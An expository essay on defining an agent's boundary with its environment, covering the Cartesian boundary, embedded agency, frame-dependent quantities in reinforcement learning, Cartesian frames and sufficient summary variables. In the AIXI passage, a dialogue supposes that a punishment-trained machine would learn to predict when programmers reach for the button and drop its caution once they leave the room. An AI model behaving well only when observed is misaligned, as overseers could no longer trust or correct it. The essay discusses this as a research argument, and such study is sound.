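# The boundary of an agent and the use of summary variables as actions and observations

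## The standard agent model and the physical exchanges it leaves out

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. A foraging animal, a chess program and a person driving to work can all count as agents. Everything outside the agent is its environment. Formal theories of agency usually describe the interaction between the two with a short list of actions the agent can take and a short list of observations it can receive. The agent's boundary is where these actions and observations pass between it and its environment.

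Real agents, however, are physical objects, and matter and energy constantly cross every part of their surfaces. Physics does not specify which actions and observations an agent has, so they must be defined some other way. One proposal treats them as summaries, a few quantities like temperature or pressure that capture everything about one side of the agent's boundary that affects the other side.

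### The agent-environment loop

In the standard model, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines it, an agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action yₖ. A rule called the policy determines this action from the history of earlier actions and perceptions. The environment then returns a perception xₖ, which depends on that history and the new action, either through a fixed function or through a probability distribution. Each perception includes a reward, a number whose total over time the agent has to maximise.

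*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a small example of the loop, in which a robot collects empty cans in an office. Apart from rewards, the robot receives only the charge level of its battery, which is either high or low. When the battery is low, it has three choices: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. If it searches, the battery may run flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3.

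In this literature, "observation" normally means the incoming data, the signal that physically reaches the agent. In the proposal about summaries, it means the summary of the environment on which the agent's behaviour depends, and an action is likewise the summary of the agent on which the environment's behaviour depends. For example, the reading on the robot's battery gauge is incoming data that conveys the charge in the battery, but the reading can be wrong if the gauge sticks. The standard model doesn't need this distinction because it assumes a perfect channel.

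The standard model also assumes that agent and environment interact only through actions and observations. Hutter formalises this by modelling them as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has a private work tape for its own computation that the other cannot access. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, compares the arrangement to a wall with two slits, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels.

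*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a proposal for a theory of agents inside the physical world, splits the assumption into two parts: that the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and that the two interact only through actions and observations. The split is useful because the second part can fail even when the first seems to hold. For example, a computer's metal case may clearly mark where the computer ends, but its fan still warms the room, and the model doesn't count that heat as an action.

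### The mushroom, the anvil and the thermometer

Yudkowsky's short 2016 reference entry, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives the assumed border its usual name, the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes and his separation of mind from body. It also gives two standard examples of violations. Someone who eats a psychedelic mushroom receives sensory information, a taste and a texture, but the mushroom also changes the computations with which that person thinks. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head permanently ends its computations. Neither event could happen in a world that respected the Cartesian boundary, because the environment could only send the agent data in a format that the agent reads. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* explains that the anvil, besides causing a sight or a pain signal, smashes the thing that does the computing, so there are no further signals.

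AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is the literature's test case for whether this omission matters. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen and has no reason to think that the game is running his brain.

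*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender, considers whether training could make up for the gap. The defender suggests lowering the reward a little whenever the machine starts to lift the anvil, until it avoids anvils without ever having the concept of its own destruction. The critic replies that some dangers come without any earlier behavior that a trainer could punish. Worse, the machine would be learning to predict when its programmers reach for the punishment button, and it would have no reason for caution once they were out of the room. This is a persuasive argument about what such a machine would probably do, but it is not a proof.

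Wyeth and Hutter set out to supply proofs, and their results are more mixed than the folklore suggests. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its perceptions. This is the most direct way to put the agent inside the world it models. In an environment that only echoes each action back, joint AIXI fails on at least one sequence of actions, because the probability it gives to the correct sequence of echoes falls to zero. After a standard rescaling of the probabilities, however, its predictions become correct in the long run for every deterministic environment. The bad sequence is also one that an adversary would pick, and it is an open question whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. The Cartesian boundary is certainly false of physical agents, but how much the false assumption harms an agent that reasons with it is only partly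 known.

In the mushroom and anvil cases, something affects the agent by a route the model doesn't list. Soares describes a game called Heating Up, in which the agent affects its environment by such a route. The agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very long computation, and the box contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0, whichever action the agent then takes.

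Adding heat to the list of actions doesn't fit Hutter's definition, in which an agent's policy is a function from histories to actions. Two programs that compute the same function count as the same policy, even if one runs slower and hotter. The thermometer responds to how the agent computes, and therefore to the work tape, which the definition puts out of the environment's reach. One could extend the definition to cover heat, but then there would be equal reason to include the fan's vibration and the radio noise from the circuits.

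### A human body at the scale of molecules

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. One of the differences it lists is that Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels.

When a person sits reading in a room at 20 °C, air molecules hit each square centimetre of their bare skin roughly 3 × 10²³ times a second, and every hit transfers momentum and energy. The body gives off about 100 watts of heat. Part of this leaves as infrared light, since skin at 33 °C radiates about 500 watts per square metre and the walls radiate about 420 back. Each breath moves half a litre of gas, or about 10²² molecules. Some of the oxygen stays behind, binds to haemoglobin in the blood, and leaves later as part of water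 or carbon dioxide. Some of the bread from lunch has become blood sugar, which the person's neurons are using for energy.

Neither the kind of physical event nor the route into the body settles which of these exchanges are observations. Light on the retina seems a clear case, since it starts the nerve signals by which the person reads. But light from the same lamp also falls on the reader's forearm, where the skin absorbs it and warms very slightly, and the absorption of a photon is much the same physical event in both places. Carbon monoxide enters with the breath just as oxygen does and binds to the same haemoglobin. It has no smell, and it can leave a person confused before he notices that anything is wrong.

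At this scale, physical exchanges don't even divide into "in" and "out". When a finger presses a key, the key presses the finger with equal force, and when a molecule bounces off the skin, the collision changes both. Each event is equally an effect of the body on the world and of the world on the body. As noted in Arbital's entry, there is also no difference of type between the atoms inside a human and the atoms outside.

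One response is to drop the boundary altogether, as Orseau and Ring (2012) do in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their framework, the environment carries out the agent's computation and can alter the agent's program and memory. They illustrate it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, but once the grid runs, the border between the patch and its surroundings may quickly blur or vanish. Orseau and Ring list "where is the boundary?" among the questions that their framework allows people to ask, but the framework does not provide an answer. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the approach seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but doubt that so few assumptions leave a useful theory of intelligence.

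The standard agent model assumes a boundary that physics doesn't contain, but a full physical description doesn't single out anything as an action. Summary variables may avoid both problems. The loop of actions and observations would then describe only a few coarse quantities, without restricting how the molecules behave.

### Microstates, summaries and screening off

The microstate of a system is its complete fine-grained state. A box with four numbered molecules has 2⁴ = 16 microstates if we record only which half of the box, left or right, each molecule is in. A classical microstate of a litre of air takes six numbers for each of its 2.5 × 10²² molecules, three for position and three for velocity.

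A summary variable is a quantity computed from the microstate that discards most of the detail. In the small box, one example is the number of molecules on the left, which can be anything from 0 to 4. Six different microstates share the value 2.

The remaining tools concern what can be learned about one variable from another, and one example works for all of them. A room is warm or cold with equal probability. It has two thermometers, each of which displays "warm" or "cold" and is correct nine times in ten. Their errors are independent.

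Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for every value of Z. In a warm room, both thermometers show "warm" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the condition holds. The readings are not independent when we don't know whether the room is warm, because both thermometers show "warm" 41% of the time and independence would give 25%.

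Mutual information measures how much you learn about X from knowing Y, or about Y from knowing X. It is the average of log [P(X, Y) / (P(X) P(Y))] over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin flip and a perfect record of its result share exactly 1 bit. The two thermometers agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits, or 0.22 nats. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent.

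Z screens off X from Y if X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, meaning that once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. Someone who sees "warm" on one thermometer should expect "warm" on the other with probability 0.82. Someone who already knows that the room is warm should expect it with probability 0.9, whatever the first thermometer shows. The mutual information between the two readings, given the state of the room, is therefore zero. If one draught misled both thermometers, so that they always erred together, it would be about 0.47 bits. For an agent, nonzero conditional mutual information of this kind is a sign of leakage, which is influence between agent and environment that the chosen actions and observations do not capture.

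The can-collecting robot has the same structure over time. Suppose that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.7. This probability is the same whether the robot has just recharged or has been searching for an hour without the battery running low, because the present charge and action screen off the next charge from everything earlier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this the Markov property and treats it as a requirement on the state, which must include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future.

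In these terms the Cartesian assumption becomes a claim that one could check. Given the history of actions and incoming data, the rest of the environment's microstate should tell nothing more about what the agent does next:

P(next action | history, environment's microstate) = P(next action | history)

Put two plates of mushrooms in front of a diner, identical in look, smell and taste, one of them psychedelic. An hour later the diner's behaviour depends on which plate it was, even when the history of everything seen and tasted is the same. The equation fails. (A set of variables for which this kind of screening does hold, between the inside of a system and the outside, goes by the name of a Markov blanket.)

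Anyone who wants to keep the loop and the physics together then has three questions to settle. The first is what counts as inside the agent. The answer matters even in software: *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that a pre-processing step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that basic quantities of the theory change with the choice. The second is which summaries should stand for each side. The small box can be summarised by the number of molecules on the left or by the number of even-numbered molecules on the left, and the definition of a summary variable does not favour either. The third is whose variables to use. Temperature is a natural choice for a physicist with a thermometer, but the agent in the room may divide up the world quite differently, and it is not obvious which of the two should decide what the agent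 observes.

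## What changes and what stays the same when the boundary is moved

A cut is a choice of which parts of the world belong to an agent and which belong to its environment, and more than one cut can be good. Each cut has a model that goes with it. Two cuts describe a process equally well if their models give the same probability to every possible course of physical events. The agent's boundary is conventional if at least two cuts describe the process equally well, because no record of what happened, however long, could then be evidence for one over the other.

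### A random number inside or outside the agent

A program draws a number r uniformly from 0 to 1, outputs 1 if r is below 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and earns a payoff equal to its output.

Suppose the random number generator is inside the agent. The agent then receives nothing from the environment before it acts. Its policy is stochastic and outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Just before the agent acts, its expected payoff is 0.7.

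If the generator is outside the agent, the agent receives the number r as an observation, and its policy is deterministic because each value of r leads to exactly one output. Just before the agent acts, its expected payoff is either 1 or 0, depending on r.

The physical process is the same in both descriptions. With either boundary, the probability that r falls between 0.2 and 0.3 and that the output and payoff are both 1 is 0.1, and the two descriptions also agree on the probability of every other combination of events. The expected payoffs are consistent too, because averaging over r gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The choice of boundary affects only whether "just before the agent acts" means before or after the draw.

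Some questions about the program therefore have no answer until we choose a boundary. With the generator inside, the agent behaves randomly and its behaviour doesn't depend on its surroundings. With the generator outside, the agent is deterministic, and its observation and output share about 0.88 bits of mutual information. If we also move the comparison of r with 0.7 outside, the agent receives a single bit and copies it. Whether to draw a person's boundary at the eye or at the optic nerve is the same kind of choice.

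### Which quantities depend on the cut

Jiang works out this dependence for reinforcement learning in general. The main example is a video game. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small picture to estimate how good each move is. An engineer can place the cut before the shrinking step, after it, or deep inside the machine that runs the game. Once the network's design is settled, many learning algorithms behave the same way wherever the cut goes, because they do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Much of the theory about those algorithms does change:

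| Quantity | What it measures | Does it depend on the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| V^π and Q^π | Expected future reward under a policy π, from a given state or from a given state and action | Yes |
| V* and Q* | The same for the best policy | Yes |
| π* and v* | The best policy, and its expected total reward from the start | Yes |
| Bellman error | How far a value estimate is from the next reward plus the estimate for the next state, on average | Yes |
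| v^π | Expected total reward of a fixed policy from the start | No |

The difference arises because V^π is defined for each state, as an average over the runs that pass through that state. A cut that changes what counts as a state therefore changes which runs go into each average. The last quantity in the table, v^π, is an average over all runs, so it can be estimated without first deciding where r belongs. For the random-number program, averaging the payoffs from 10,000 runs will usually give a result within 0.01 of 0.7.

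Bellman error, by contrast, depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose someone estimates the program's payoff at 0.7. With the generator inside, the estimate is exactly right and the error is zero. With the generator outside, the estimate is too low by 0.3 when r is below 0.7 and too high by 0.7 otherwise, so the mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The estimate and the runs are the same in both cases, so a learner that can't tell one value of r from another can't find out which figure is correct, even with unlimited data. Sutton and Barto had already constructed examples in which no one could learn an estimate's Bellman error from data, and Jiang considers this obvious once one sees that the error depends on the boundary.

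Recording the state doesn't always help. Jiang imagines an adversary who picks one of two worlds by a coin flip. In one world, every outcome is a fair coin flip. In the other, a fixed rule, which the adversary chose at random, assigns a 0 or a 1 to each state. If there are far more states than data points, the learner will almost never see the same state twice, and the two worlds will produce data that look alike. No algorithm can then identify which world it is in much better than by guessing.

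The choice of cut can also change what a theorem promises. In another of Jiang's examples, the learner has only one action, and it pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. On one cut there are two equally likely situations, A and B, and the action pays 1 in A and 0 in B. On the other cut there is a single situation with a random payoff. The learner always predicts 0.5 and doesn't distinguish A from B, so both descriptions fit everything it does. A standard guarantee for learners of this type is

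v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v is the average payoff that the learner achieves, and v* is the best possible average, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it equals 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to zero. ε_approx is the mean squared gap between the true values and the learner's best available prediction. With one situation the gap is 0, so the theorem guarantees a payoff of at least 0.5. With two situations it is 0.25 and the guarantee drops to −0.5, which is useless because payoffs are never negative. Jiang proves a replacement theorem that gives 0.5 on both cuts and whose assumptions use only averages over data that the learner could naturally generate.

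The best policy depends on the cut because the cut determines which policies are available for comparison, even though it doesn't change what any given program does. In the random-number program, always outputting 1 earns the maximum on either cut. But suppose the program instead earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the generator's next number will be below 0.5. If the agent observes the generator's memory, the best policy computes the next number and always guesses correctly. If the agent has no access to that memory, the best policy guesses correctly only half the time.

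Jiang calls the most extreme cut "boundary 0". Any random step in an environment can be rewritten as a deterministic function of the state, the action and an extra random number. At boundary 0, all the extra numbers are drawn at the start and stored in the environment's state, so everything afterwards is deterministic. The best policy for this cut can therefore use the random numbers for every future step when it chooses an action.

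A policy like that can be terrible to learn from. In Jiang's example, an agent makes a series of moves that determine a number p between 0.5 and 1. The task then ends in state A with probability p and state B otherwise, and each state has its own winning action. A learner that can't tell the states apart should use its earlier moves to make p as large as possible, then play the winning action for A. An expert that can tell them apart wins every time whatever p is, so it has no reason to choose earlier moves that raise p. Its demonstrations may therefore contain nothing that the learner can use.

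Jiang points out that resetting a system to an earlier state and running it again also depends on the cut. If an experimenter restores the whole memory of a game, including the random number generator, the same random events will happen again. If the experimenter only repeats the earlier moves until the same screens appear, the next random event can turn out differently. Each type of reset implements one of the cuts, but both cuts can correctly predict the results of both resets, so the experiment doesn't show that either is the true boundary.

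### Bohr's stick and the claim that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They break a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on such a choice.

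Abel and colleagues call the boundary condition "individuality", and illustrate it with an example they attribute to Niels Bohr, via a memoir by the physicist Oskar Klein. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of how the person acts and observes, or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. It is natural to put the boundary at the tip of the stick when the person is using it to feel for a kerb in the dark, and at the hand when they are checking the stick for cracks. Drawing also on Jiang's results, Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that important quantities can change with the choice of boundary.

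The obvious objection is that moving the boundary just changes which system is being described. A person with a stick can reach further than a person without one, but this doesn't make reach observer-dependent, because these are two systems, each with a definite reach. Abel and colleagues grant that it is natural to think a different boundary picks out a different agent, but reply that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone, because the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

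The random-number program seems to support their position somewhat better than the stick does. The fourth condition requires that a system's outputs respond to its inputs. The program has no inputs and fails this condition when the generator is inside the boundary, but when the generator is outside, the program's output depends on its input in every run. Moving the boundary can therefore affect whether there is an agent at all, as well as how much that agent can do. Someone who objects to the stick example can still give the same answer here, that the program with its generator and the program without it are two different systems, each of which either meets the condition or doesn't.

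So the argument depends on the other conditions, where the system stays the same and something else varies. Abel and colleagues say that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one uses to describe it. They also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could count as having the goal of doing so, and that one needs some further principle to rule this out as trivial. These arguments are reasonable, but Abel and colleagues describe them as "purely philosophical". They leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work.

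### The options of a team and the options of one player

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), from a neighbouring literature, treats the boundary mathematically. It starts from a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of A, E and a rule that assigns a world in W to each pair of an option and a state of the environment. When the sets are finite, the frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and worlds as entries.

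For example, suppose that Ana and Ben are defending a goal against Cal. Each of the three goes either left or right, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. LRL is the world in which Ana goes left, Ben goes right and Cal goes left. If the agent is the team, the table has four rows and two columns:

| | Cal left | Cal right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana left, Ben left** | LLL | LLR |
| **Ana left, Ben right** | LRL | LRR |
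| **Ana right, Ben left** | RLL | RLR |
| **Ana right, Ben right** | RRL | RRR |

If the agent is Ana alone, Ben's choice becomes part of the environment, and the table has two rows and four columns:

| | Ben left, Cal left | Ben left, Cal right | Ben right, Cal left | Ben right, Cal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana left** | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR |
| **Ana right** | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |

Both tables contain the same eight worlds. If x, y and z are the choices of Ana, Ben and Cal, the same function f(x, y, z) gives the world for both tables. The team's frame groups the inputs as ((x, y), z), and Ana's groups them as (x, (y, z)). Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the team's table to Ana's "externalizing", because it moves Ben's choice from the agent to the environment, and they call the reverse step "internalizing".

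Moving the boundary does change what the agent can guarantee. Suppose Cal scores unless at least one defender goes to the same side. The team can always prevent a goal by sending Ana left and Ben right, a row in which both worlds are safe. Ana alone can't guarantee this, because neither of her rows is safe in every world. If she goes left, Cal scores in LLR, and if she goes right, Cal scores in RRL. So whether the agent can stop Cal depends on the cut, although the rules of the game and the eight possible results are the same.

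The number of options also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If the table records only whether Cal scores, it makes no difference which defender goes to which side, and two of the team's rows become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same option, so the team has three options instead of four.

Moving the boundary differs from giving up an option. If Ana and Ben agree never to go left together, they lose the first row of the team's table and two of the eight worlds become impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues treat both changes as ways of getting a smaller agent, or subagent, from a larger one. They also prove that one can get any subagent by first giving up some options and then moving part of what remains into the environment.

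Cartesian frames are limited in how they can describe the random-number program, because they treat everything on the agent's side as a free choice. Internalizing the random number r produces an agent that can choose r and so make sure that it always gets paid. A program that only contains a random number generator can't choose r. Describing that program properly requires probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work.

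The framework describes the options on each side of a boundary that somebody has already chosen, but it doesn't find agents. When Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the theory in his newsletter, he told readers not to expect a result that shows how to look at a neural network and find agents within it.

### Dividing atoms and factoring states

The most familiar way to draw a boundary is to partition the atoms in the world, marking each one as inside or outside. Cartesian frames suggest a more general method, which is to factor the set of possible world states into two variables, one for the agent and one for the environment. Every combination of their values must be possible and must correspond to exactly one world state.

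Every partition of the atoms gives a factorization if the atoms' states can vary independently. The agent's variable is the state of all the atoms inside the boundary, and the environment's variable is the state of all the atoms outside it. But many factorizations don't come from a partition. The smallest example has two switches, each either up or down, so there are four possible states. One can specify the state by giving the positions of both switches, the position of the first and whether the two match, or the position of the second and whether the two match. These are the only three ways to split the four states into two yes-or-no variables, and only the first comes from partitioning the switches.

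Stairway lights often have a switch at each end of the stairs and a lamp that is on when the switches match. Whether the switches match is a property of the pair rather than of either switch. For someone who cares about the lamp, that variable is more useful than the position of either switch.

This generality is helpful because some agents aren't fixed collections of atoms. A human body gains and loses atoms with every breath, and a computer program can move to entirely different physical memory and keep running as before. A list of the atoms in either one will be out of date within a day, but a variable such as "the state of the program" can still apply.

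Requiring a factorization is also stricter than requiring a Cartesian frame. In the game with eight worlds, the players' choices factor the set of worlds, because each combination of choices leads to a different world. If the worlds differ only in whether Cal scores, several combinations lead to the same world. The table is still a valid frame, but one can no longer work out from the world what the agent did.

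Real physical states sometimes fail the requirement for the opposite reason, because some combinations are impossible. A finger and a key can't occupy the same space, so the position of one limits the position of the other. The division of the world into an agent's state and an environment's state is therefore only approximate at the surface where they touch, which is where most of the interaction takes place.

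### Why a conventional boundary need not be an arbitrary one

Having many cuts available doesn't make the choice among them arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues use that word for the commitments that make up a reference frame. Even if several cuts describe a process equally well, many others may describe it worse.

One way that a cut can be worse is by having more leakage. In the random-number program, leakage from the environment into the agent is the mutual information between r and the output, given the observation. If the machine stores r as a 32-bit number, the cuts compare as follows:

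| Where the generator is | What the agent observes | Length of the observation | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Outside | The number r | 32 bits | 0 bits |
| Outside | Whether r is below 0.7 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Outside | Whether r is below 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| Outside | Nothing | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

The models in the rows with leakage make false predictions. In the last row, the generator is outside and the agent supposedly observes nothing, so the model has to treat r and the output as independent. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to r being at least 0.7 and the program outputting 1, which never happens. Anyone who records both numbers will soon notice the mistake. The models in the rows without leakage all agree with the data, so the choice between them is strictly a matter of convention.

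Leakage can't be the only standard, however, because we can always remove it by adding more observations and actions to the list. Suppose a cut puts every second transistor of a computer's processor inside the agent and the rest outside. If the list includes every signal that passes between the two halves, there is no leakage, but the list may have billions of entries for each tick of the processor's clock. A cut around the whole computer might need only the keyboard, the screen and a few cables. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the second is simple enough to use. Even in the table above, one bit recording whether r is below 0.7 works as well as all 32 bits of r.

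Low leakage and simplicity together are not enough either. If the agent includes everything in the universe, nothing crosses the boundary, so there is no leakage and nothing to list. The same is true if the agent contains nothing. Both boundaries do as well as possible on the two standards but are uninformative. We also need a reason to care about a particular system, such as wanting to predict or train it. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames for their power to predict or explain, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to treat certain systems as agents. However, they say it is still unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

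Jiang's example of useless demonstrations shows how the purpose of a description can determine where to draw the boundary. On boundary 0, the task description is accurate and the expert's policy is optimal. But someone who wants to train a learner that can't see the generator's memory has to describe the task in terms of what the learner can see, or the learner may learn nothing.

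## How a few summary variables can stand for a microscopic exchange

Enormous numbers of molecules and photons cross the boundary wherever it is drawn. A description with only a few variables on each side can still be accurate if most of the detail in that exchange doesn't affect the other side. This can happen between any two physical systems, so it is easier to start with stars and gases, which involve no agent.

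### When a summary is sufficient

Let X be the microstate of one system and Y the state of another. A summary f(X) is sufficient for Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every microstate that can occur. In other words, f(X) screens off X from Y, and someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every molecule.

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on what it has to predict. In the box with four numbered molecules, suppose a gauge responds only to the number of molecules on the left, perhaps with some error. That number is then sufficient for predicting the gauge's reading. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, the number contains only about 2.03 bits of information, compared with 4 bits in the microstate. But the number is not sufficient for predicting a gauge that responds only to molecule 3. If two molecules are on the left, the probability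 that molecule 3 is one of them is 0.5 given only the number, while the microstate specifies which half it is in.

The term "sufficient" comes from statistics. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that any one-to-one transformation of X is sufficient, since it loses nothing, but that the interesting summaries have far fewer dimensions than X. The smallest sufficient summary groups all the microstates that give the same probabilities for Y and records only the group. For the gauge that responds to the number on the left, there are at most five groups.

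John Wentworth, an independent researcher who is trying to define abstraction mathematically, uses stars as an example. The plasma inside a star is in constant, complicated motion, but the motions inside two distant stars are almost independent once we know each star's mass, momentum and centre of mass. Seven numbers per star, one for mass and three each for momentum and centre of mass, therefore stand in for a microstate with more than 10⁵⁷ particles.

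The law of gravity explains why so few numbers are enough. At a distance r from a star of mass M, the pull is GM/r² plus corrections for the uneven arrangement of the star's mass. If we measure r from the centre of mass, the correction proportional to R/r is exactly zero, where R is the star's radius, and the largest remaining correction is proportional to (R/r)². For the Sun and its nearest neighbour, 4.2 light years away, R/r is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Even if the Sun were badly misshapen, its pull on that neighbour would therefore be within about one part in 10¹⁵ of GM/r².

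The seven numbers are enough to predict the other star's motion, but not everything that can be observed from near that star. For example, an astronomer there could see flares on the Sun through a telescope, and flares depend on the details of the plasma.

### How noise removes detail

Far from a star, the details of its interior have little effect on its gravity, because the corrections they add shrink with distance. In many other exchanges, noise along the way removes the detail.

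Suppose someone flips a gold coin and a silver coin and sends both results down a line of clerks, each of whom copies the previous clerk's note. Every clerk copies the gold result correctly but gets the silver result wrong with probability 0.1. Two mistakes cancel out, so after n relays the silver result is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2:

| Relays | Chance that the silver result is correct | Information left about the silver coin |
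|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.0083 bits |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 bits |

The gold result still carries its full bit after 20 relays, and someone at the end of the line who ignores the silver result loses only 0.0001 bits. For that person, the gold result is an almost sufficient summary of both coins.

Noise destroys much less information if a system carries that information in many places. Suppose each clerk sends 15 copies of the silver result, each copy has an independent 0.1 chance of going wrong, and the next clerk takes a majority vote before writing 15 new ones. After 20 relays, about 0.99 bits now survive. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, uses a rotating gear as a physical example. One can estimate how fast the gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, because all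 the patches turn together. But a patch carries almost no information about the exact velocity of a single atom on the other side of the gear.

Detail can also disappear over time inside a single system. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), Soares imagines a box of gas in which someone has to predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long interval. Molecules in air travel much further between collisions than their own width, so each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by a hundred or more. A molecule collides about once every 0.14 nanoseconds, so an error of one part in 10²⁰ ruins the prediction after only about ten collisions, or 1.4 nanoseconds.

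Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could still get the answer right. For everybody else, the best forecast depends only on the average energy per particle. For nitrogen at 300 K, the forecast for the velocity in any direction is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 300 metres per second. Soares argues that no level of knowledge between these two is useful, so a somewhat more intelligent physicist wouldn't find a variable beyond energy that improved the forecast.

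### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what survives a very long series of relays. Its name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Jenner, Lang and Chan's formal version starts from a Markov chain

X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …

in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Each variable must be either discrete or absolutely continuous, which means that it has a probability density. The theorem states that there are then functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

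1. For every t, P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)), so fₜ(Xₜ) is a sufficient summary of Xₜ for predicting X₀.
2. As t grows, fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞. This means that the chance of a gap larger than any fixed size between fₜ(Xₜ) and f∞ goes to zero.

The line of clerks is a Markov chain as long as each clerk sees only the previous clerk's note. If the tenth clerk could ask the first to repeat the results, he could recover lost information and the theorem wouldn't apply.

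In physical applications, each Xₜ is everything that happens at one of a series of nested surfaces, such as layers of air around a toaster. Physical influences travel through neighbouring places, so whatever reaches an outer layer must pass through the layers inside it. The function fₜ can differ from layer to layer because a signal can change form without losing information. If the toaster warms the air by 5 degrees at one distance and 1 degree at another, someone who knows the ratio can learn the same thing from either layer.

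The proof takes fₜ(Xₜ) to be P(X₀ | Xₜ), the full set of probabilities for X₀ that an ideal reasoner would have after seeing Xₜ. This summary is sufficient by construction. To show that it converges, the proof uses the mutual information between X₀ and Xₜ, which can't increase along the chain and can't fall below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it must therefore level off. For a Markov chain, the amount lost between layer t and any later layer t + k is

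I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ)

where I stands for mutual information. Once the left side is close to zero, the right side is too, so someone who has seen the later layer would learn almost nothing more about X₀ from the earlier one. Both layers must then give almost the same probabilities for X₀.

For the two coins, fₜ(Xₜ) consists of the gold result, which is certain, and a probability for the silver coin. After 20 relays, that probability is either 0.506 or 0.494, depending on the last note. In the limit it is 0.5, and the only information left is the gold result.

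Wentworth's formal statement in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* requires the summaries of successive layers to be equal with probability 1 in the limit. Quantities that are copied imperfectly can still survive, as one of his examples shows. Someone measures a piece of string, cuts two new pieces to match, and throws the original away. They then cut two pieces to match each of the new ones, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with a standard deviation of, say, 1 mm.

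After ten rounds, there are 1,024 pieces. A single piece differs from the original length by about 3.2 mm, and this error keeps growing. But the average length of all the pieces is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it, because each round averages over more errors than the last. The averages in rounds 10 and 11 typically differ by about 0.02 mm. Successive averages are almost certainly never exactly equal, but they carry information about the original length indefinitely. They also include the errors from the first few rounds, so what they preserve is not quite a property of the original string.

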